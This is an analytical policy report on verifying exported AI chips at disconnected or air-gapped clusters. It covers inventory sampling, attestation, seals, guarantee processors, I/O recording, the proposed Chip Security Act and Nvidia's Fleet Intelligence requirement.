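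The best reply is that an attacker would have to block renewals for the whole grace period, and the issuer could switch to a backup before it ends. But protecting against forgery can make blocking easier. Petrie's two-thirds rule for signing licences would require six signatures from a group of nine regulators, so an attacker, or a government with enough influence, could stop all renewals by keeping four of them from signing.

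Buyers may also refuse chips that a foreign government can let expire. Nvidia's slogan, which the Action Fund quotes, is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." An operator in a third country might reasonably worry that the US government would withhold renewals during an unrelated trade dispute. The Action Fund argues that broad export restrictions encourage other countries to invest in Chinese technology. Chips that could expire during a dispute might have the same effect.

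For some buyers, though, the alternative is no chips. O'Gara and colleagues argue for continued sales to third countries on the assumption that the authorities could deactivate chips found in export-controlled countries. CNAS argues that controls built into chips do not require secret monitoring or back doors, and an expiry rule stated in the sales contract would not be secret. This reply is persuasive for a buyer who would otherwise get nothing, but much less so for one who could buy the same chips today without conditions.

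### The case for failing closed

If chips keep working when contact stops (fail open), an operator who expects to fail a check has an incentive to disconnect first, because a failed check is evidence against the operator, while a missed one is hard to distinguish from 2,000 ordinary outages. If chips stop working instead (fail closed), disconnecting no longer helps. CNAS proposed operating licences partly to deal with users who refuse checks.

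Failing closed also works where nobody can enter the site. A host state can turn inspectors away at the border, but it cannot renew a licence without the issuer's key. Petrie adds that if developers discovered very dangerous capabilities in a frontier model, regulators could delay licences for everyone. The delay would eventually stop isolated clusters too, but it would also stop thousands of lawful operators.

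The best reply to the argument about disconnecting is that an automatic stop would mainly harm lawful operators. A violator who plans to go offline has time, privacy and a motive to defeat the mechanism, while a lawful operator leaves the chips alone and is shut down by every false alarm. In the example with 20 lawful outages left after the grace period, suppose 4 of the 5 violators could defeat the mechanism. An automatic stop would then halt 20 lawful sites and 1 unlawful one.

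That reply is less convincing in the case of ordinary smugglers, who may be good at paperwork but poor at hardware engineering. Its strength depends on how well the mechanism resists tampering by the chip's owner, and the designs for this remain untested on real AI chips.

The verifier could also penalize disconnecting without stopping any chips, by refusing to approve further purchases, repairs or technical support for an operator who stays silent without an explanation. This would matter to a cloud company that plans to buy newer chips every year, but not to a buyer who wanted 10,000 chips once and already has them. The case for failing closed is strongest for buyers of the second kind.

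### Whether the rule should differ by site

The decision rule gives different answers for different sites because p, H and L vary. Two eight-chip servers running for a year would complete about 2 × 10^23 operations, roughly 2% of the EU threshold, while the example cluster passes that threshold in a month. An automatic stop at the smaller site could prevent little harm, so it is probably enough for the chips there to keep running and alert the verifier. A large cluster in a place with frequent smuggling has a higher p and H, so a fixed grace period followed by a slowdown or stop is easier to defend.

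CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, and recommends that the Commerce Department choose the required security features for each export context. The response to a missed check could also vary by context. The issuer could write the grace period and the final response into each signed licence, so that identical chips followed different rules in different places. A courier could deliver a new rule with the next batch of licences.

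However, a lenient setting moves with the chip. If a hospital's chips fail open and somebody sells them to a smuggler, they will fail open in the smuggler's data centre too. The issuer could make the lenient setting expire unless someone renewed it, but then the hospital's chips would still fail closed, only later. Operators would also have a reason to describe their sites as essential, so somebody would have to check these claims before granting an exemption.

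A cluster disconnected by government order needs different treatment from one that its operator built offline. At a site built offline, the countdown can start from each scheduled courier visit. The disconnected cluster has no courier schedule, and the two governments may need months to negotiate one. A contract could settle this in advance by requiring the operator to accept couriers within, say, 30 days of any disconnection, but the operator could not comply if the host state also blocked the couriers.

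### Who could set the rule

In commercial licensing, customers often have some say in the length of the grace period. Nvidia lets sites with a local licence server configure it, and GE lets customers choose any length up to 54 days. An export scheme could similarly let operators choose a grace period up to a maximum set by an outside body, though the scheme's designers would still have to decide which body that should be.

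Chipmakers understand the hardware best, but Petrie would keep them out of licensing decisions because of their conflict of interest. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is comfortable with companies holding location data and notifying the authorities when they find credible evidence of diversion. Stopping a customer's machines is a much greater power, and the Action Fund notes that companies profit from every chip sold, wherever it ends up.

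O'Gara and colleagues favour government oversight because public bodies are more likely to pursue safety without commercial influence. Foreign buyers may still distrust the exporting government, which has its own diplomatic and commercial interests. CNAS recommends coordinating standards with allies such as Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. That would make the rule less dependent on one government, but the country hosting the example cluster might not be one of these allies.

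Shared signing could give the host state a role, with it and the United States each holding a key. If either signature is enough to renew a licence, neither government can shut the cluster down alone, but the host state can keep diverted chips running. Requiring both signatures would let either government shut the cluster down. Adding a third signer, such as an international body, would allow a rule that any two of the three signatures renew the licence. Neither government could then shut the cluster down or renew the licence alone, provided that both trusted the third signer.

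Any rule for what a chip does when contact stops has to be in place before the link is cut. After that, the chip follows the last rule it received, and the operator or the host state decides whether it can receive a new one.

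## Checks that work without an outside connection

A verifier who cannot reach a cluster over a network can still send a person to look at it, leave equipment in the building, or rely on rules that the hardware enforces by itself. These methods differ in what they prove, how often somebody has to repeat them, and what the host state has to permit.

### Counting chips by random sample

The simplest check is a physical inventory. IAPS's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* recommends random visits in which an auditor checks that the server count matches expectations and picks a few servers for closer inspection. At the example cluster, the inspector would count 1,250 servers, pick serial numbers at random from the delivery list, and ask to see the matching chips. The list could come from a chip registry, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*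 considers highly feasible within a year.

The inspector does not have to see every chip. If a share p of the chips is missing, each random pick has a chance of 1 − p of landing on a chip that is present. The chance that all n picks are present is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of noticing at least one missing chip is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of the 10,000 chips are missing and the inspector asks to see 300 chosen at random, the chance that at least one of those 300 is missing is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. This formula treats each pick as independent, so the chance is very slightly higher if the inspector never picks the same chip twice.

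| Missing chips | Sample of 100 | Sample of 300 | Sample of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (0.1%) | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 40 (0.4%) | 33% | 70% | 98% |
| 100 (1%) | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, an inspector needs to sample about 3 / p chips, where p is the fraction missing, whatever the size of the cluster. If 1% are missing, a sample of 300 is enough for a cluster of 10,000 chips or 100,000. Smaller thefts are harder to detect. Someone who removed 40 chips from the 10,000-chip cluster would have a 30% chance of passing one inspection of 300 chips, but less than a 3% chance of passing three if the inspector drew a new sample each time.

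The chance of detecting a substitution also depends on how the inspector draws the sample. The 300 chips would be spread over about 267 servers, and reading their labels probably means switching those servers off and opening them. Opening 38 servers and reading all eight chips in each would be much quicker. But if somebody had replaced 12 or 13 whole servers with dummies, also about 1% of the cluster, the inspector would have only about a 32% chance of opening at least one of them.

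An inventory proves only that certain chips were in the building on the day of the visit. Inspectors have to repeat it because the chips could be moved the next day. IAPS estimates that about 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, depending on how inspectors divide their visits between large and small sites. If they divided visits in proportion to the number of chips at each site, they would visit the example cluster about every six weeks. IAPS presumably counts a diversion as detected once an inspector visits the site, because a sample of 300 chips from the cluster would have only a 3% chance of including one particular chip.

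Visits also need to come at short notice. An operator that knew the date a month ahead could borrow back any chips it had sold. A host state that takes three weeks to issue a visa would give the operator similar warning, even if unintentionally.

Sampling can deter theft without catching every case. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography that cheating is not worthwhile when the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the gain. If 40 chips would sell for $1.2 million and an inspection has a 70% chance of exposing the sale, any penalty above about $1.7 million makes the expected loss larger than the gain. The price is illustrative, and the rule assumes that someone would impose the penalty.

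The main obstacle is labour. On-site inspections are effective but costly and should be reserved for high-risk exports, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces US export controls, has a small budget and outdated technology. Even the $450 million requested for fiscal year 2027 would probably not be enough, according to the same report. BIS already carries out some checks after shipment. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026) examined whether BIS had carried out those in China and Hong Kong on time. Private auditors accredited by BIS could do more of the work, but no accreditation system exists yet.

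### Attestation with an inspector in the building

A label identifies a chip only if nobody has moved the label. A chip's signature is much harder to counterfeit, so an inspector could also have the chips sign fresh challenges, as in attestation by courier. With the inspector in the building, the replies would take minutes instead of days.

Software could collect replies from all 10,000 chips at once. The inspector would then have staff unplug every network cable from a random sample of servers and repeat the challenge from a computer connected directly to each one. If the right chips still answered, they would almost certainly be in that server, unless someone had extracted their keys or hidden a radio link. If the cables stayed plugged in, the replies could come from another building over a connection the inspector had not found.

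This would give the verifier the location evidence that couriers cannot provide, along with each chip's identity and firmware. Like the inventory, it would be valid only for that day.

If the operator's security staff refuse to let the inspector connect a laptop to the cluster, the inspector could dictate the challenge to an employee and watch them type it into one of the operator's own machines. A 32-byte challenge is only 64 hexadecimal characters. The signed replies would still have to leave on a disk, or the inspector would have to bring reference data and check them on site. This procedure is an extrapolation from Nvidia's existing command-line tool, not an established method of export inspection. Someone would have to test how long it takes and how much work it interrupts.

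### Video walkthroughs

In a remote video inspection, an auditor watches live video from the building and tells the person with the camera where to go. The auditor could pick a rack at random, ask for a server to be opened, and read the serial numbers. Because the auditor doesn't have to travel, a verifier could do this every month. The camera needs an outside connection even though the cluster does not, and an operator that keeps its chips offline for security may not allow cameras near them. Recording the inspection and taking the video out on a disk avoids the connection but gives the operator time to edit the video.

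*Near-Term Verification Methods* warns that video is easier to stage or manipulate than a physical visit, and mentions AI-generated footage as one risk. An operator could also stage a video without AI by showing real servers in the wrong building, since rows of racks look much alike anywhere. An unbroken tour from the street into the building would make this harder, though a good enough synthetic feed could include the street. CSET's comparison also found that video inspections fell short on security.

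Asking a chip to sign a challenge on camera would not prove the chip's location, because the operator could forward the challenge to a chip elsewhere, as in attestation by courier.

*Near-Term Verification Methods* suggests using delay-based checks to look for anomalies, then following up with video or a visit. An air-gapped cluster cannot do the delay checks, so video would have to be the routine check. Video is probably good enough to catch an operator that has lost track of its chips, but it is much weaker against one prepared to lie on camera.

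### Seals and cameras between visits

A tamper-evident seal is a sticker, wire or enclosure that shows damage if somebody opens it. An inspector could seal each of the 1,250 servers to its rack and record the seal's number. At the next visit, an intact seal would suggest that nobody had opened or removed that server since the last one, so the inspector could concentrate on servers with broken seals. A one-day check can then cover the whole period between visits, as long as nobody can copy or reattach the seals.

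Ordinary repairs complicate this because they can also break seals, and a smuggler could hide a few thefts among them. Data from Meta's training of Llama 3 suggest one unexpected hardware failure for every 50,000 hours of chip operation. At that rate, the example cluster would have almost five failures a day, or about 134 between visits 28 days apart. Not all of them would require someone to open a server, but if each did, and each was in a different server, repairs would break more than a tenth of the seals before the inspector returned.

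Cameras can help explain broken seals. *Mechanisms to Verify* suggests cameras and perimeter controls where routine inspections would be too infrequent to detect chips being removed, and cites nuclear weapons treaties as a precedent for this level of shared monitoring. The cameras don't need a network, since they could record to a locked box that the inspector opens at the next visit, if the host state lets foreign recording equipment stay in the building.

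In the draft, Cankaya does not rely on seals alone, because full protection against a highly capable adversary is unlikely soon, "if ever". The proposed setup also includes cameras, sensors or guards around the equipment for as long as it is in use. Seals and occasional visits may be enough against commercial smuggling, but a seal cannot stop anyone and only leaves evidence for an inspector who can return.

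### Guarantee processors

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) would put the check inside the machine. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which each AI chip shares a sealed enclosure with a small secure processor. All data and instructions going to or from the chip pass through this processor, which can stop the chip from carrying out an instruction that would break an agreed rule.

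Suppose the rule limits how much computation may go into training one model. Each guarantee processor keeps a running total of the operations behind every intermediate result and passes that total to the next chip along with the result. The processors add up these totals as training proceeds and block any step that would exceed the limit. Because they enforce the rule themselves, nobody outside has to receive a report.

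The enclosure has to stop the owner from removing the processor. Sensors, such as a fine wire mesh around the enclosure, would detect an attempt to break in. The chip would then erase its secrets and permanently disable itself, for example by blowing microscopic fuses. A battery would keep the sensors running when the power is off. In one version, the chip would also disable itself if the battery ran out, so a spare chip stored for too long could be lost without any tampering.

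Petrie and colleagues expect such chips to work in an air-gapped site. The site would routinely need only one thing from outside, new firmware when the rules change, and a courier can bring that. Several parties would have to sign each change, so no single government could impose one. The owner could also compile the firmware from published source code and check that it does what its developers claim.

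The designers may still want to force updates so that nobody stays on old rules indefinitely. The 2024 report suggests that the processor could block a chip that has not had an update for, say, three months. A site with a courier every 28 days could meet that deadline, but the fail-closed problem would return, because a host state could stop the whole cluster within three months by blocking couriers.

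The report's remedy is a permanently approved set of basic rules that any chip can return to. These rules might only limit how many chips can work together. With a limit of 500, the example cluster could keep running indefinitely as 20 separate groups. It could still serve many customers but would be much less useful for a large training run. If the enclosure holds, this seems a better response to lost contact than shutting the chips down or leaving them unrestricted.

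It is uncertain whether a tamper-responsive enclosure for AI chips would withstand attack. Companies already sell such enclosures for the small processors that protect banking and other secret keys, but AI chips give off far more heat and need faster connections. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible, but they did not know whether it could resist a state and expected development to take several years. They described a prototype costing less than $5,000 per unit that was not meant to meet all the security requirements. *Mechanisms to Verify* gave a more optimistic estimate for a version added to existing chips, allowing one to two years for development and another for production and fitting.

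Guarantee processors are still a research project in 2026. A paper from April of that year still lists tamper-proof enclosures for AI chips among proposed solutions. Cankaya recommends that researchers strongly de-prioritise work on processors that two rival states could both trust, because there is no accepted way to prove that a complex chip contains no hidden flaw. That objection is weaker for the example cluster, because its operator already trusts American chips enough to buy them.

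### Recording what enters and leaves

Inventories, seals and signed firmware measurements don't show what a cluster has computed. Two proposals from 2026 describe how to find out by recording the cluster's inputs and outputs and checking a sample later. Both are mainly for agreements between rival states, so they assume a much more capable opponent than an ordinary smuggler.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, would place a gateway device on every cable between the cluster and the outside world. The method has five steps:

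1. **Capture.** The device computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each group of messages that passes through. Any change to the messages would change the hash.
2. **Commitment.** Only the hashes go to the verifier. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator an identical copy, so the operator can confirm that nothing else is leaving.
3. **Storage.** The operator keeps the original messages.
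4. **Challenge.** Weeks or months later, the verifier picks some hashes, and the operator has to supply the messages behind them to a secure facility. The operator cannot substitute more innocent ones, because their hashes would not match.
5. **Recomputation.** The facility runs the declared work again on the same inputs and compares the outputs.

If enough samples pass the check, the verifier can conclude that the cluster spent its time on the work the operator declared and had little capacity left for anything else. The device would also rewrite unused fields in each message and send messages at fixed intervals, since an operator could otherwise hide information in those fields or in the timing.

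Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the operator of a 100,000-chip cluster sending out text as fast as it can would need to store about 1,260 petabytes a year. This would cost roughly €22.5 million, which they put at under 1% of the cost of the data centre. The example cluster, a tenth of the size, would need 126 petabytes and about €2.25 million. These estimates are deliberately high, and better data management could cut them by orders of magnitude. The verifier's secure facility would be a separate expense.

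The largest unsolved problem is leakage through the AI's answers. Rerunning a model on different hardware can give slightly different results, so the verifier has to tolerate small deviations, and an operator could use that tolerance to smuggle out information. The paper estimates the leak at about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word). For 200,000 chips, that adds up to 40 megabits per second, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The example cluster would need about 46 days at the same rate per token. More exact recomputation could prevent most of this leakage, and recent work suggests this is possible without much loss of speed.

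Nobody has yet validated the device in hardware. According to the paper, a demonstration should take a small team of engineers a few months. The paper leaves physical monitoring of the building to others, although the scheme depends on the gateway being the only way out.

### How isolation helps the verifier

The MIRI draft treats an air gap as part of the solution to that last problem. The recording is complete only if no data can bypass the recording devices. An undeclared cable or radio link would let an operator run a hidden job and send the results out unseen. Cankaya would therefore isolate the chips from everything except the recorded connection, and have sensors and guards watch for any other connections.

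Isolation makes it easier to verify a cluster by recording its traffic, because the verifier has to watch every connection, and a site with only one is far easier to watch than a site with hundreds. By contrast, isolation usually makes verification harder, as with a check that times replies, which loses evidence with every missing connection. A cluster with a recorded connection is not fully air-gapped. At a site with no connection at all, the verifier could apply the same idea to disks by hashing the contents of each one at the door, which might be simpler, since a guard can count disks.

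The isolation around the chips does not have to be perfect. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to keep hidden channels below kilobits per second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak. A short message, such as the answer to a single question, could still get out, so the limit works better against model theft than against secret use of the models.

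The draft also proposes moving the recomputation into the operator's building, so that confidential data never leaves. At least three small computer systems, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party, would rerun the sampled work inside their own air gap and release a result only if they all agreed. These systems need much stricter protection because they handle the operator's secrets, and even a few leaked bits could matter. But they might fill only three racks, which are easier to guard than a whole data centre.

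Random sampling keeps the work manageable, and the formula is the same as for counting chips. If 1% of the recorded jobs broke the rules, rechecking 300 jobs chosen at random would find at least one violation about 95% of the time. Nobody has built the system yet, but Cankaya's target is for it to cost less than 10% of what the monitored hardware costs, and ideally less than 1%.

Engineers do not know enough about what traffic normally enters and leaves an AI data centre, or about how to install and power the recording devices securely. Training is harder to record than answering users' questions, because it moves far more data between chips. The parties would also need a way to tell whether a mismatch came from cheating or from a random hardware error, because false alarms could otherwise cause the agreement to collapse. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025),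 verification inside data centres could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort.

Recording everything is probably excessive for export control, because a verifier who wants to know whether 10,000 chips are still in a building can count them. Recording becomes worthwhile when the terms of sale also limit what the operator may compute.

### What the host state has to allow

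| Check | What it shows | When to repeat it | What the host state must allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random inventory | The sampled chips were there that day | About every six weeks on IAPS's estimate | Entry at short notice |
| On-site attestation | Identity, firmware and location that day | At each inventory | Entry, and signed replies going out |
| Live video | What the camera showed | Monthly, or when something looks wrong | Pictures going out |
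| Seals and cameras | Whether anyone opened or moved a server | At each visit | Equipment left in place, and return visits |
| Guarantee processors | The agreed rules apply, if the enclosure is intact | When the rules change | Import of the chips, and delivery of updates |
| Recorded inputs and outputs | What the cluster computed | Continuous recording, regular samples | Permanent equipment, guards and inspections |

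*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that governments may see inspections as intrusive and object on grounds of privacy or sovereignty. If the example cluster served the host state's army, even a state with nothing to hide would find it hard to let an American inspector open servers and copy files. Local auditors or a mixed team might be easier to accept, but the verifier would have to trust them.

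*Mechanisms to Verify* argues that greater access can often take the place of technology that does not exist yet. This is encouraging where the host state wants the arrangement to work. It helps little where that state has just ordered the operator to disconnect, because the same government controls visas, customs and entry to the building. Guarantee processors are a partial exception because they keep applying the last agreed rules after the inspectors have left, but nobody outside could then confirm that the enclosures were still intact.

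A verifier that is refused access could block further sales, as it would after an unexplained loss of contact. A refusal is harder to explain away than a lost connection, because someone has to decide to refuse. The verifier would know who had stopped the inspection but would have learned nothing new about the chips since its last visit.

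## How US legislation and Nvidia's requirements treat isolated sites

The Chip Security Act will partly determine whether an isolated cluster has to admit inspectors, open a network link or do neither. The bill would require exported AI chips to have some means of detecting illegal diversion. It was not yet law in early December 2026, but its chances were good. On 4 December, Eastland reported that Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. People familiar with the talks told Eastland that the Act had changed little and that the full package could appear within days.

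### Versions and deadlines

Representatives Bill Foster, a Democrat, and Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced the Act in the House in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee later approved it unanimously, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access*. On 28 June 2026, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed adding a fuller version of the Act to a larger House bill. The negotiators may have changed some details since then, but the amendment is the best guide until they publish their final text.

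The 2026 committee text, as Rehman quotes it, required chips to have a security mechanism "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text requires one only as far as this is consistent with recommendations that the Commerce Department must first send to Congress. The operator of an isolated site would therefore have less reason to argue about what is practicable and more reason to try to influence those recommendations.

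The June deadlines all run from the day the Act becomes law. For illustration, the dates below are counted from an assumed enactment date of 31 December 2026.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce recommends mechanisms to Congress | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes regulations | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
| Final rule, and chips must have a mechanism | 1 year | 31 December 2027 |
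| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | 2 years | 31 December 2028 |
| Commerce may require stronger mechanisms | 2 years after that assessment | 31 December 2030 |

Rehman thinks these periods are far too long and notes that the 2025 version had shorter ones. Before the bill was introduced, Reuters reported that Foster wanted to give Commerce six months to write the regulations.

On a plain reading, the requirement covers chips that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country after the rule takes effect. If the example cluster's 10,000 chips arrived in 2026 and stayed where they were, nobody would have to add a mechanism to them. If the operator sold them to another company in the same country in 2028, the requirement would probably apply. But the June text also lets Commerce verify and record the owner and location of chips that have already left the United States,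 so the older chips could still be checked in some way.

### Four kinds of mechanism

Huizenga's amendment lists three examples of a chip security mechanism and leaves a fourth category open.

| Option | Does it need a network? | What an isolated site would have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic on-site audits or inventories | No | Entry to the building |
| Periodic attestations by a trusted company | No | A company in continuous control of the chips |
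| Ping-based location verification | Yes, a live two-way link | A connection for timing |
| Other mechanisms or combinations | Depends on the mechanism | Evidence that gives Commerce "significant confidence" |

The amendment does not mention air-gapped sites. Its wording allows the audits that some supporters recommend for such sites, since the first option needs no connection, but it does not specify who carries out the audits or who pays. A seller would presumably have to write a right of entry into the sales contract, because the chips have to be "secured" by a mechanism and an inspector can visit only after delivery.

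The word "periodic" is also weak. Rehman points out that it does not require visits to be random or at short notice, so an operator could prepare for them. Commerce could fix this in its regulations without further action by Congress.

In the second option, "attestation" means a company's statement that it can account for all the chips, not a signature from the chips themselves. The company must be headquartered in the United States, be a subsidiary of a US-headquartered company, or satisfy Commerce that it is reliable. It must also keep secure, continuous control of the chips through operation, repair and disposal. An American cloud company that ran the example cluster itself could probably meet these conditions without any network link. A local operator would first have to persuade Commerce that it is reliable. It is unclear how the control condition would then apply, because that condition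 mentions only US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries.

The fourth option could cover evidence that a courier carries out of the site on a disk. Signed replies alone would probably not give Commerce significant confidence, because an operator can forward the challenges to chips in another country. Signed replies combined with an annual audit might give that confidence, and the June text expressly allows combinations.

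All four options need only show that chips have not gone illegally to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or another country that Commerce adds to the list. This is easier than proving that each chip is still in its original rack.

The first set of requirements is also limited to techniques feasible on the day the Act becomes law. This probably excludes sealed landmarks and guarantee processors, which no one has yet deployed on AI chips. Commerce could consider them later as stronger mechanisms, but the June text does not direct it to mandate any location check that needs physical changes to the hardware.

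### Who chooses the mechanism

Commerce, rather than the operator, would choose from this list. An isolated site could therefore comply easily if the final rule accepted audits, but would have great difficulty if it required pings from everyone.

Some supporters describe the Act as if its main purpose were to require pings or something similar. In a letter on export enforcement, Senator Tom Cotton's office wrote that the Act would require location verification for export-controlled chips, but conceded that "no tool is foolproof". Eastland describes the version in the defence package more broadly, saying that chips sent abroad would need either location tracking or inventory monitoring. If that is accurate, negotiators have kept the audit option.

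Huizenga's amendment lets Commerce vary the mechanism by region and by party, depending on the risk of diversion and on US security and foreign policy. It has no explicit provision for varying the mechanism by type of site. Commerce could assign audits to an operator whose clusters are all offline, since that operator is a party. But Commerce might have to approve two mechanisms for an operator with one connected cluster and one isolated cluster. The wording seems loose enough to permit this, but a cautious official might want it stated in the rule.

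Another provision could help the operator of a cluster that its host state has disconnected. The proposed regulations must explain how the rule would apply in countries with data localisation or data privacy laws, and must offer flexibility where those laws call for a different approach. A statute that kept machine data inside the country would clearly qualify, but a one-off security order to disconnect a single building might not. In that case, the operator might have no lawful alternative to pings.

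The waiver in the June text is of little use to an individual site. Commerce may waive requirements only if they unduly burden American competitiveness, conflict with national security, and leave a problem with foreign chips that existing export powers have not solved. It must also send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis at least 30 days in advance. The drafters evidently had competition from foreign chipmakers in mind rather than laboratories that keep their servers offline.

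Isolated clusters inside the United States would face no requirements, because the June text does not direct Commerce to apply them to chips there. A laboratory abroad with 10,000 chips behind an air gap would need an approved mechanism, but an identical American laboratory would not. Because of this exclusion, chips that a smuggler buys from an American owner and ships abroad may have no mechanism, unless the chipmaker installs the same one on every chip it sells.

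### When a check fails to confirm anything

Under the clause of Huizenga's amendment most relevant to lost contact, the final rule may require someone to notify BIS, the export control agency, whenever mechanisms "fail to confirm that any covered integrated circuit product has not been illegally diverted".

Because of the double negative, a report would not require evidence of diversion, only that the mechanism had failed to rule it out. A chip that stops responding to pings meets that condition, whatever the reason.

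The reporting duty is optional, and the rule would have to allow "reasonable time for persons to verify or repair" the mechanism before a report was due. This is in effect a grace period that ends in a report instead of a shutdown. Commerce would set the length of the grace period and would have to decide who reports, which could be the operator, the exporter or the chipmaker.

Suppose Commerce allowed 30 days and the example cluster relied on pings. The host state cuts the link on day 1. The operator finds nothing wrong with its equipment and cannot lawfully restore the connection. On day 31, someone has to tell BIS that 10,000 chips are unconfirmed, though they are still running at full speed. If the rule let the operator substitute an audit during those 30 days, an inspector could confirm the chips and no report would be necessary. The June text neither provides for this substitution nor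 prevents it.

If a site was offline from the start and Commerce had approved audits as its mechanism, a lack of network contact would not count as a failure, but a missed or refused audit would be reportable. Whether a lack of contact was reportable to BIS could therefore depend only on which mechanism Commerce had approved for the site.

The usefulness of the reports would depend on the repair time. In the earlier illustration of 1,000 connected sites, waiting for most ordinary outages to end would cut the reports reaching BIS from 2,005 a year to 25. An agency with a small budget could properly investigate 25 reports a year, but probably not 2,005.

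The reporting clause also covers evidence of tampering, including efforts to disable or circumvent a mechanism. Someone who disconnects a cluster from the network on government orders has literally disabled its ping check, and the June text does not distinguish their motive from that of a smuggler who does the same thing. Breaking any regulation under the Act would violate US export control law, so operators would have good reason to want that distinction in the final rule.

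### No requirement for an off-switch

None of this would make a chip stop working. Under the June text, "nothing in this section may be construed to direct" Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing here would restrict a chip to working within an approved area.

If contact with a cluster ends, the Act would leave the chips running, which chip designers call "failing open". The verifier might receive an alert, but people would have to respond. According to Infobae, the system's main limitation is that the authorities could learn that chips were not where they should be but could not disable them.

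However, the clause means only that the Act does not order Commerce to require off-switches; it is not a ban. A neighbouring clause preserves Commerce's existing enforcement powers under other laws, and whether those powers would cover an off-switch is a separate legal question. The Act gives buyers no guarantee against one, so a buyer who wants that guarantee would have to look for it in the sales contract or the chip's design.

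### Nvidia's requirement for neoclouds

Nvidia could impose its own checks before the Act takes effect. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to enrol in Fleet Intelligence to be official partners, a status that brings a public endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips. Enrolment otherwise remained voluntary.

On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to all non-US neoclouds. Its statement describes Fleet Intelligence as a tool customers can use to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. The statement gives no start date and makes no provision for customers without a network connection. According to TechRadar, Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the rule or what the penalties will be.

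A fully air-gapped neocloud would have trouble complying. Nvidia's *Usage* states that the operator must exchange an access token for credentials over an encrypted internet connection to enrol a server, so a server that never goes online cannot enrol. The software can still save readings to files in offline mode, but Nvidia has not indicated that these files would satisfy the November requirement.

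This problem may affect few isolated sites, because air-gapped clusters are more likely to belong to armies, government laboratories and other owners that use the chips themselves. Nvidia's requirement doesn't apply to these owners, so it mostly covers sites that are already easy to contact. The most likely exception is a neocloud that builds a private, disconnected cluster for a government.

Nvidia's *Overview and prerequisites*, a guide to its Mission Control software for running AI data centres, recommends air-gapped deployment for most installations. The guide mainly covers installing software from local copies, so some of these sites may still let a few approved messages out. Even so, customers who follow this advice could find it hard to run a service that must contact Nvidia every minute.

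The November statement includes one check that works offline. Nvidia will continue to visit customers' sites after delivery to verify that products are still there. The sensible arrangement for an isolated neocloud would be to accept these visits instead of enrolling, which Nvidia could offer without changing its software.

It is also unclear whether Fleet Intelligence would satisfy the Act. Nvidia could not simply vouch for its customers' chips under the attestation option, because it does not control or operate them. The ping option requires a trusted landmark server, so compliance would largely depend on whether such a server or the customer's own machine measures the delay. When Nvidia launched the service, Jacobs judged in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it was unlikely to work as an anti-smuggling control because operators could decline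 to take part. The November requirement addresses that objection only for neoclouds.

Enrolled customers may also gain some advantage with regulators. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes a sales executive whose company serves customers in Malaysia, one of five countries to which advanced chips now need an export licence because of the risk of diversion. He would gladly promise to install Fleet Intelligence if that helped his customers get approval, but a buyer planning an air-gapped cluster could not make that promise.

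### The industry's objections

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association objected that the Act's requirements were untested and potentially unworkable. The objection has some force against pings, which developers have demonstrated on AI chips but never used to enforce rules on millions of them. Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips, according to Reuters, but it has no reason to falsify that location. The objection is weak against audits, since BIS and Nvidia already check chips at customers' sites. Audits are the least novel part of the Act and also the most useful for a cluster that cannot answer pings.

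The June text partly addresses the objection by limiting the first requirements to feasible techniques and ordering Commerce to consult industry, but it does not address the commercial complaints. The Information Technology Industry Council, another group that includes Nvidia, argues that the chip bills could undermine US competitiveness and complicate export control policy, according to The Straits Times. Industry executives quoted in Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* expect a chilling effect on export deals, particularly if chip tracking becomes mandatory.

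### Foster's plan for operating licences

Foster co-sponsored the Chip Security Act and intends to go further with a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced processors, according to Infobae. In 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* reported that he already wanted to prevent chips from booting without a proper export licence, and that this would be much harder to build than a location check. The Act does not include this boot restriction.

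Foster's prospects may have improved, because Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and he will be in the majority when he introduces the bill. A majority that supports location checks might not support off-switches, though, and the June text's clause on kill switches suggests that its drafters wanted to keep the two separate.

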